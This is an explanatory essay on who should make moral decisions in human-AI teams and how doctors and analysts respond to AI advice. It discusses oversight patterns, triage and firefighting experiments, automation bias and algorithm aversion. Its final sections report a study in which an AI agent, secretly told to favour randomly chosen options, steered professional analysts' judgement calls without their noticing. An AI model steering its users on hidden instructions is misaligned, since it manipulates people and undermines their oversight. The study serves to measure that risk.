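If all four are true, people should make the moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the need for moral judgement with a case from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small block of flats, and the American soldiers below do not know whether civilians are inside. They can destroy the building, enter it at greater risk to themselves, or withdraw. The laws of war require them to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep harm in proportion to the military aim, but these principles give little guidance when nobody knows who is in the building.

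The rule still allows a machine to carry out a decision that a person made beforehand. For example, a crew that launches a guided torpedo has already decided to sink the ship. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe harder cases, such as a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a particular ship and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. People gave the orders in both cases, but "threat" leaves far more to interpretation than a torpedo's target does. The researchers conclude that there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

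The same problem arises in allocating intensive-care beds. An ethics committee can set every weight in the triage formula, so that the software only applies the committee's decision. But if the committee tells an AI agent to favour "patients who will benefit most", the agent has to decide what counts as benefit.

### Whether AI systems grasp moral reasons

Recent evidence weakens the claim that AI systems cannot recognise moral reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading language models scored about 70% against these checklists when they analysed the dilemmas freely. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, the models' checklists captured 84% to 89% of what the philosophers'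 contained on a sample of 100 dilemmas. In a larger comparison of eleven models, points that only the models raised outnumbered points that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

The models can evidently identify which considerations matter, but it is less clear whether they can weigh them. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, captured 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored only 54% when it had to write an analysis. Listing considerations seems to be easier than weighing them, and someone who allocates beds has to weigh them.

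Tests of how consistently models make moral judgements have produced conflicting results. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant details changed how many moral features eight models listed, but had much less effect on the content. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. These findings could both be right, since a model may list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) say that most tests are too easy because they use prepared scenarios that already highlight the moral features. Such tests also rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information, as a doctor must when a patient's record is incomplete.

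A sceptic can accept that models score well and still deny that they understand anything. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). A model might imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. It adds that current models lack moral competence if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

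Consistency matters more for delegation than whether the model truly understands. A hospital could not rely on a system that gave the bed to Ben or Anna depending on how a nurse or doctor phrased the question, but it could test for this. A system that passed would seriously weaken the claim about moral reasons, even if philosophers still disagreed about what it understood.

### Better choices and answerable ones

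If a machine would choose better than people, reserving the decision for people could lead to more deaths. This is a serious objection. But even if a system predicts survival more accurately than doctors, no test can show that it chooses better between Anna and Ben until people agree on what the allocation is meant to achieve. Once they agree, they have made the main moral decision, and the software can carry it out. The objection therefore supports letting machines apply a rule more than letting them choose one. It is strongest where people accept a rule but apply it badly, for example because they are tired or favour patients who resemble them.

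A choice may also wrong someone even if it leads to the best result overall. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, gives the example of a driverless car that minimises expected deaths by sacrificing a passenger who never agreed to it. The example illustrates the disagreement but does not settle it, because someone who thinks that only the number of deaths matters will not be persuaded.

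The claim about answering for decisions does not depend on how well machines reason. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that people have legal personhood and robots do not. Parks emphasises what the people affected lose when no recognisable person can explain the decision, apologise or repair the harm. An AI system could write an apology to Ben's family, but it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate them.

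This requires some person to have understood and accepted what the system would do, but not to approve every case. A manufacturer answers for a pacemaker without approving each heartbeat, and a hospital could answer for its triage software in a similar way. The requirement fits van Diggelen and colleagues' allowance for decisions made in advance, and it is a stronger basis for their rule than doubts about machine reasoning, which better systems may remove.

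People also prefer humans to make moral choices in driving, medicine and war, according to research cited in *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023). This gives a hospital a practical reason for caution, since families may refuse to accept a machine's allocation. But the preference is not evidence that people choose better, because the same paper notes that people sometimes prefer a human even after seeing an algorithm do better.

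### Impossible and empty tasks

Keeping a decision with a person does no good if that person cannot make it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving people moral tasks without the time or information to perform them. If a self-driving car suddenly returns control in a difficult situation on the motorway, the driver becomes responsible for a choice he or she has no real chance to make. The driver is then a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for a failure he or she had little power to prevent.

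A task can also leave the person nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always displayed six actions, but an AI system disabled those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the last one every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

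Participants whom the software left with one action were more accurate in the first nine situations than those with two, four or six, but felt less morally responsible for a crash. Neither accuracy nor felt responsibility differed significantly among the other three groups. Two options were therefore enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility, but the software improved decisions only when it left participants no choice.

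This is awkward for anyone who wants human oversight to provide both safety and someone responsible for the decision. If a machine is reliable enough to leave only the right option, the person who selects it adds little, and it would be unfair to blame them when the machine fails. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers could add a pseudo-choice that changes nothing. Their study measured how responsible people felt, and a person can feel responsible without having any real control.

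### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide a task and pass it between them. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) used such patterns to compare ways of handling moral decisions, and van Diggelen and colleagues later added more. The table gives the main patterns.

| Pattern | When the person decides | What the person has to do | Main weakness |
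|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set in advance | Before the machine starts | Foresee moral problems and set rules for them | The person knows less about the actual situation |
| Watch and take over | While the machine works | Follow the whole task, notice a moral problem and step in | There may be too much to follow, or too little to stay alert |
| Take over with an explanation | While the machine works | Watch for moral problems and get the context from the machine | The explanation may bias the decision |
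| Machine calls the person | When the machine detects a moral problem | Stay available and catch up quickly | The person never hears of problems the machine misses |
| Machine advises | After the machine's analysis | Weigh the advice and decide each case | The person may trust the advice too much or too little |
| Machine applies the person's values | Before the machine starts | Describe those values accurately and keep them up to date | The values may be hard to express, and nobody checks each case |

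Van Diggelen and colleagues use the example of a surveillance drone that flies low over an area and comes across civilians. An operator who is watching can decide on the spot whether a thorough search matters more than the civilians' privacy, or the operator can forbid low flight over civilians before the mission starts. Deciding in advance leaves more time to think but provides less information about the situation. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and leaving room for last-minute changes. For example, a hospital could have a committee set its triage rules before an emergency but allow the doctor on duty to depart from them.

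People can also decide in advance where a machine may act. Goalkeeper, a naval defence system, fires by itself only at fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

In the patterns where a machine explains or advises, its influence is easy to overlook. In an example from van der Waa and colleagues, a surgeon interrupts a robot to treat a complication. The robot reminds the surgeon that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life so much that it conflicts with the patient's earlier wishes. The surgeon still makes the decision, and the reminder probably improves it. But a robot that mentioned only the risk of death would have pushed the surgeon toward treatment. A Radboud University thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, found that people who did pandemic triage with a biased agent did not correct for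 its bias when it gave no explanations.

The usual argument for deciding in advance is that it reduces workload. Van Diggelen and colleagues tested a virtual-reality mission with robots on eight soldiers. Several said they valued control but did not want to approve many of the robot's activities to get it. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

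### The pandemic triage experiment

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested three ways of dividing the work in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds. Twenty-one participants without medical training played a doctor with three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited places for treatment at home. Each round brought 16 fictitious patients. Participants did the first round alone and then worked with an AI agent in three further rounds, in random order:

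- **Advice.** The agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the participant decided.
- **Division.** The participant assigned some patients to the agent. It could return patients with similar scores, or those for whom it had no suitable bed.
- **Advance instruction.** The agent triaged every patient, using the guidelines and the values that the participant had stated earlier.

The researchers measured three kinds of control. For subjective control, they asked participants how much in control they had felt and how content they were with four of the decisions. Normative control was the share of decisions that followed the triage guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience. Moral control was the match between the decisions and the participant's own values on age, sex, marital status and profession.

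Overall, only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, largely because there were too few beds. Teams followed the guidelines most often when the participant and the agent divided the patients, and next most often when the agent advised. Both arrangements led to significantly better adherence than having the agent work from advance instructions. More of the simulated patients also survived under these two arrangements. When the agent decided for all the patients, participants reported less moral load (effort spent on moral considerations). Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which medical experts tended to distance themselves from an agent's decisions, even though they had been told to stay critical.

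According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when they received advice or divided the work. That conclusion rests on the guideline scores, because neither self-rated control nor contentment differed significantly between the rounds.

The guideline scores are an imperfect measure of control. The nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so a participant who sensibly saved a bed for someone sicker could lose marks. In the advance-instruction round, the participant's views on age and profession could also replace those in the guidelines, and an agent that faithfully followed those views would then score worse. The low score might mean that the participant had lost control of the agent, or that the agent had obeyed someone who disagreed with the guidelines.

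The measure of moral control did not work. Scores were close to zero in every round, even when the agent applied the participant's own values. Bed shortages may have overridden those values, but the researchers mainly blame their method, a few short questions that gave participants little reason to reflect. Any pattern that relies on people to state their values in advance could have the same problem.

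Participants followed the guidelines least often when they worked alone, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of the agent working from instructions. The solo round always came first, so they had less practice in it. Even so, the result does not suggest that people make better moral decisions alone. It supports keeping a person involved and giving that person help, although a simulation with 21 lay participants is weak evidence about hospitals.

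### Agents that choose when to ask

A machine that calls a person for moral decisions needs a rule for when to call. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built one for simulated firefighting robots, with help from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade. They asked 54 people to rate how morally sensitive various situations were and used the answers to predict sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, the prediction was

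sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes the building can burn before it collapses) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

If the building is very hot, the victim is far from the source and 50 minutes remain, the sensitivity is 3.97. With 20 minutes left, it rises to 5.47. The less autonomous of two agents passed a decision to the participant when the sensitivity exceeded 3.5, and the more autonomous one did so above 5.0, so only the less autonomous agent would pass on the decision with 50 minutes left. The researchers placed these thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which survey respondents, on average, became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. Setting the thresholds this way is another technical choice that is also a moral one, because it uses average comfort to determine who decides whether to risk a firefighter's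 life.

Seventy-two participants, mostly young and university-educated, worked with both agents and could take back any decision or hand one over. A third received only basic information about each decision. Another third also saw how much each feature of the situation contributed to the sensitivity score, and the rest saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The less autonomous agent passed 71% of decisions to people, while the more autonomous one passed 19%. Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent and overrode its allocations less often, but their score for meaningful human control was only slightly higher with it, at 50.6 out of 100 against 46.9. With the more autonomous agent, participants could intervene but took back only 27% of the decisions that the researchers thought a person should make.

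Participants who saw possible consequences took back more decisions than the others. With the more autonomous agent, the difference grew as the situations became more sensitive. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that explaining consequences makes people more aware of their moral responsibility. In interviews with 22 participants, some who had seen consequences or feature contributions gave control and responsibility as reasons for stepping in, while those with only basic information gave other reasons. A list of bad outcomes may instead make people more nervous about leaving a decision to a machine. The type of explanation made no significant difference to the share of victims rescued, so it is unclear whether the extra interventions improved anything.

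Explaining consequences did not raise the control score either. The score equals the lowest of five measures, including how well participants understood the agent and how responsible they felt. Understanding was most often the lowest, so an explanation could change people's behaviour without changing their score.

The researchers also conclude that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous agent, but their direct evidence is weak. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the agents. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. If people were equally likely to prefer either agent, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time. The lower rate of overrides is better evidence because it reflects what all the participants did.

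### The case for artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent is a system that can make moral decisions itself. Engineers can try to build one by programming in ethical principles, by training it on people's judgements, or by combining the two. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues thought that existing technology could not produce a system able to make moral decisions alone in every situation. They wrote this before language models could produce the kind of moral analysis that Zhu and Lazar tested.

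The practical case for such systems begins with situations in which no person can decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain why armed forces want autonomous machines: an enemy may jam the radio link, events may move too fast, or there may be too many robots for the available operators. The machine will act anyway, so it might as well be built to take moral considerations into account. One reply is to keep machines out of these situations, as navies do by limiting where Goalkeeper may fire on its own. But van Diggelen and colleagues accept that a general ban has moral drawbacks too, because it may expose soldiers to gunfire when a robot could have gone instead.

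A limited form of moral agency is also hard to avoid. A machine can alert a person to a moral problem only if it recognises the problem. If the drone fails to detect civilians, it keeps flying at low altitude and intrudes on their privacy without anyone having considered it. Unless a person monitors everything, which adds to their workload, the machine needs some moral competence of its own. Van der Waa and colleagues call such a machine a partial artificial moral agent. It is compatible with the rule that people make the moral decisions, provided that it recognises those decisions well enough.

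Fully independent moral agents are more controversial. Van Diggelen and colleagues allow that people might indirectly control a machine's decisions if all its values came from them, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control over very capable machines. Their main worry is that a machine without grief, fear or regret may offer only a shallow simulation of morality. How serious this is depends on why those feelings matter. If regret matters because it makes a doctor more careful, engineers may find another way to make a system careful. But engineering won't solve the problem if only someone who can feel the loss has the standing to choose who gets a hospital bed.

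Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues object to describing AI as ethical because this encourages people to expect moral abilities it may not have. They would place the duty to behave ethically on the people who develop, test and use the system. This is sound advice about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how the drone should respond when it meets civilians after losing contact with its operator.

### Shared moral agency and the choice of person

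Parks draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another, to ask whether a system helps people notice and meet each other's needs. He rejects the question of whether the human or the machine "really" decides. A car that alerts its driver to a cyclist in the blind spot extends the driver's attention, much as an artificial limb restores movement. Agency is shared in this case because the machine's perception and the driver's judgement both contribute to the action. If a car instead sacrifices its passenger without consent, it takes the decision away from the people involved. Parks still leaves moral understanding to people, so his view is not an argument for machine moral agents.

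Shared agency describes real teams better than the idea of one person making one decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the use of an autonomous weapon into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself, with moral decisions throughout. The danger is that people may take "shared agency" to mean shared blame. Participants in Faas and colleagues' experiment held the AI system about as responsible as its developers, although most philosophers deny that a computer can be morally responsible. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review of experiments, also found that people engage less morally with artificial partners than with human ones. However, that finding concerns how people treat the partner and does not show that they care less about a patient.

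Giving the decision to "the person" also leaves open which person. Parks suggests that a driverless car could ask its passenger to choose between protecting the occupants and minimising harm overall. This respects the passenger but gives no say to the pedestrians, whose lives are also at stake. The triage simulation has a similar flaw, since a patient could reasonably object to losing a bed because of a doctor's private views on marriage. Being well placed to notice what a rule has missed does not entitle the user to write the rule. The official Dutch triage guidelines were meant to implement ethical safeguards set by the federation of medical specialists, so a doctor on duty would mostly have applied a moral decision that others had already made.

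## How people judge when an AI advises them

A doctor who applies a triage rule written by others still has to judge how ill each patient is, often with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Hospitals that buy such systems usually hope for complementarity, in which the doctor and the AI together decide better than either does alone. This standard is hard to meet, because a tool can make every doctor who uses it more accurate and still leave them all less accurate than the tool alone.

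### Whether people and AI do better together

The best-known evidence on complementarity is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To pool scores from different scales, it expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of people or AI performed better alone.

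How well a person and an AI performed together depended largely on which was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
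|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When a person and the AI disagree about whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, only the AI would be right on about 33% of reviews, and only the person on about 15%. Someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would score 88%, someone who always sided with the AI would score 73%, and someone who tossed a coin would score 64%. The hotel group actually scored 69%, so they had some idea of when to trust the AI, but would have done better to accept all its answers. On the same assumption, the bird group could have scored at most 95%, and it came close. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

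The kind of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. There were few creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds was statistically significant. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments gave each of them a fixed part of the work.

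Most of the AI systems in those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and extract data. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pair still fell 0.35 short of the better partner, despite the more capable AI.

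In 2024, neither explaining the AI's answer nor dividing the work made a significant difference. In the new analysis, however, pairs that divided the work did better by both standards, and pairs in which the AI explained its answer gained more over people working alone. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught.

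How much the shortfall matters depends on whether the AI could lawfully and safely do the job alone. If a doctor has to make the decision anyway, the useful comparison is with a doctor working without AI, and by that standard AI usually helps.

### Doctors with AI

Clinical research shows a similar pattern. Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in a 2025 paper and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. The paper's abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), a post on a health-information forum. But the teams did no better than the AI alone, according to the conclusion quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside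 their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other.

Earlier research found that doctors with access to an ordinary language model did no better than doctors without it, and did worse than the model alone. One explanation was that the doctors lacked practice in prompting it. Some of the same researchers therefore tried to improve the cooperation in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). The doctor and GPT-4 each analysed the case, and GPT-4 then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis.

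Seventy doctors worked through written cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs, and 85% when the AI went first. The new design helped the doctors, since an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring found no significant gain. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores, so the trial provides no evidence that the doctors improved on the AI.

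In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials and found that doctors using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. Documents improved in quality, but about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors.

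People and AI sometimes do better together than either does alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts that a doctor had revised, compared with 65% for texts by doctors alone and 53% for texts by the AI alone. The study was done at a single hospital. Its task was writing, so the result fits the earlier finding that human-AI pairs do better at creating things than at choosing between options.

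The wider literature can give a more favorable impression of human-AI teams. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from such teams, but the studies usually measured short-term task performance and seldom patient outcomes. Many studies also have no group in which the AI works alone. The Swedish mammography trial had no such group, so it could show that AI improved screening but not that radiologists and AI were complementary.

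In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that once AI reliably outperforms doctors at a task, a doctor who steps in to correct it will probably make the results worse, Medical Economics reports. The loss of 0.54 in the 2024 meta-analysis supports their argument. However, they acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of the four have financial interests in medical AI companies. The averages also describe only how people have used AI advice so far. In the hotel example, people were only 55% accurate, but they had information that could have raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 88% if they or the designers had known when to use it.

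### How people miss a machine's errors

An overseer can miss a machine's error through complacency or automation bias. Complacency is failing to look for errors, and it sets in when the machine usually works. Automation bias is looking but being persuaded by the machine despite evidence to the contrary. In both cases, the record shows that someone approved a wrong answer. To tell which one occurred, a hospital would need to know what else a doctor looked at before approving the answer.

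Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues showed that doctors can follow an AI's labels even when they have seen evidence against them. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in July 2026. An AI had labeled patients with a fictitious disease as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, and the treatment worked moderately well for both groups. The doctors saw the results, yet judged the treatment highly effective for patients labeled "highly sensitive" and moderately effective for the rest. In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, and the doctors failed to notice that it did nothing. They did about as badly as laypeople had in an earlier study. Viñas suggests that the labels led the doctors to see a causal connection that was not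 there.

The order in which people hear answers also matters, because they tend to stay close to the first one. This is called anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. Experts' own accounts are therefore a poor way to tell whether an AI has influenced them.

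An AI can also anchor on a person's answer. Everett and colleagues wanted the AI to give an independent analysis even when the doctor had gone first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had already seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation is partly counting their own opinion twice. Even so, the order made no significant difference to the overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors scored about 9 points higher when the AI went first. The likely reason is that the AI was usually right, so anchoring on its answer usually helped, though anchoring does harm when the first answer is wrong.

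Advice that helps overall can still do harm in some cases. After doctors in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. An aid that misses a difficult cancer can falsely reassure a reader who would otherwise have found it, and the most skilled readers would have found the most.

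### Why a better machine is harder to check

A more reliable machine makes fewer errors, but each one is harder to recognise. Suppose a radiologist who reads 95% of films correctly when working alone answers the same yes-or-no question as a machine. The table shows roughly how often the two will disagree if their errors are independent.

| Machine's error rate | Disagreements per 1,000 films | Radiologist is right | Machine is right |
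|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 2% | 68 | 19 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 55 | 5 | 50 |

A radiologist who disagrees with the least reliable machine is right about two-thirds of the time and should usually insist, but one who disagrees with the most reliable machine is right less than a tenth of the time. A radiologist who always deferred to the most reliable machine would catch none of its errors but would still be more accurate than one who never deferred. To be useful, the radiologist needs to recognize the few disagreements in which the machine is wrong, perhaps because the patient's history contradicts its answer.

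Following a reliable machine's advice can be sensible, so a single wrong answer that a doctor accepted does not prove automation bias. The evidence for bias is stronger when people accept advice that contradicts information in front of them, as the doctors did in Viñas and colleagues' experiments.

Rare errors also give people little reason to keep checking. A radiologist who reads 50 films a day with the most reliable machine will encounter an error about once every four working days, and may not learn of it until much later, if at all. Each film approved without trouble makes careful checking seem less necessary. The radiologist and the machine may also make mistakes on the same films, as people and the system tended to do with the Serengeti photographs. The radiologist would then be right in even fewer disagreements than the table suggests.

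### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to distrust and override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Emanuel and colleagues say that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest in highly trained experts, including doctors.

A milder version is to listen to the advice but give it too little weight. In a keynote described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them by one common measure of accuracy. Yet its help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they underweighted its output, a tendency Rajpurkar's team calls "automation neglect".

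Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia and an AI's estimate is 80%. If the AI's record justifies giving its estimate twice the weight of the doctor's, the combined estimate is 60%. If the doctor instead gives their own estimate twice the weight of the AI's, the result is 40%. In a hospital that treats patients above 50%, this patient would then go untreated, even though the doctor moved a third of the way towards the AI's estimate.

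Doctors trust machines too much in some experiments and too little in others. Both can happen if people give all advice much the same weight, which is too little for good advice and too much for bad advice. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would then reduce one fault and increase the other. A hospital also can't tell from overall accuracy which fault is causing the harm. The hotel group could have lost its four points by rejecting good advice a few times without reason, or by rejecting advice many times and partly offsetting the loss by catching the AI's errors.

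The 227 radiologists gained most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the AI made their performance worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed a form of deferral in which the AI hands doctors the cases it is not confident about, and doctors see its advice only when they are unsure. The 2026 meta-analysis associates this kind of division of work with better results, but it relies on both the AI and the doctor being less confident when they are likely to be wrong. Rajpurkar also warned that a single policy could help some radiologists and harm others.

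### Wrong advice, or wrong advice from a machine?

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of automation bias with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as ordinary medical sources. One group received recommendations without planted errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower across all six cases. If the accurate recommendations helped both groups equally, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three cases with planted errors.

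Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would mislead doctors in this way. A mistaken laboratory result or a colleague's confident misdiagnosis can do so too, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection correctly identifies a limit of the trial. Both groups received advice from the same machine, so comparing them shows the effect of wrong advice but not whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Viñas and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation, since the labels always came from an AI.

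An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving doctors the same wrong recommendation and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a senior colleague or a reference book. If the doctors who believed it came from an AI followed it more often, or looked up less information before accepting it, the AI label would have an effect of its own. If all the groups followed it equally, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. Wiles and colleagues used this kind of design when they gave managers the same flawed documents under different labels.

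The experiment would also need a group of physicians who received no advice, to separate the harm done by wrong recommendations from the benefit of correct ones. Correct recommendations probably raised the scores of Qazi and colleagues' first group, so part of the 14-point difference may be help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors.

A hospital that wants to prevent misdiagnoses needs to know why doctors accept wrong advice. If doctors are too ready to believe machines in particular, the hospital could change how the software presents its advice or train doctors to question it. If they believe any plausible recommendation, those measures wouldn't stop them from accepting wrong ones in referral letters and handover notes. The main danger from AI would then be that it can give many doctors the same wrong recommendation at once.

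### When there is no single right answer

All of these studies assume that a correct answer exists. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that researchers cannot define overreliance without one, since it means accepting wrong advice. But much expert work consists of choosing between several reasonable options. Anthropic's October summary of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), reports that the researchers tested the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the important choices.

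*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 professional analysts were asked to evaluate a programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. The programme subsidised advice for farms, and about 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up. The board would extend the programme if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis, and had to make five decisions, each between two options set out in the paper.

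| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how their results changed over time | Compare their results directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Those that signed up | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
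| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

An expert could defend either side of each decision. According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each of the first four could also move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The board's threshold was 3% to 4%, so these four decisions could largely determine the recommendation.

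For each analyst and each decision, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and told the agent in hidden instructions. The agent had to argue honestly, was not allowed to falsify data, and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew none of this. Because the agent's preference was random, any tendency for analysts to agree with it had to come from the agent's influence.

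On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent supported it than when it supported the other one.

Many of the analysts probably had no view when the agent gave its opinion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. IT之家, another Chinese outlet, reported in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated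 expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

### What the analysts said influenced them

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some of them almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. Those who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

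This resembles the estate agents' denials, but it is weaker evidence of self-deception. A person who accepts a good argument can honestly give it as their reason without mentioning who made it. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would find sound reasons and almost no sign that the AI agent had supplied them.

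### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the fifth decision. Its support for extending or ending the programme shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance with so few analysts (p = 0.069).

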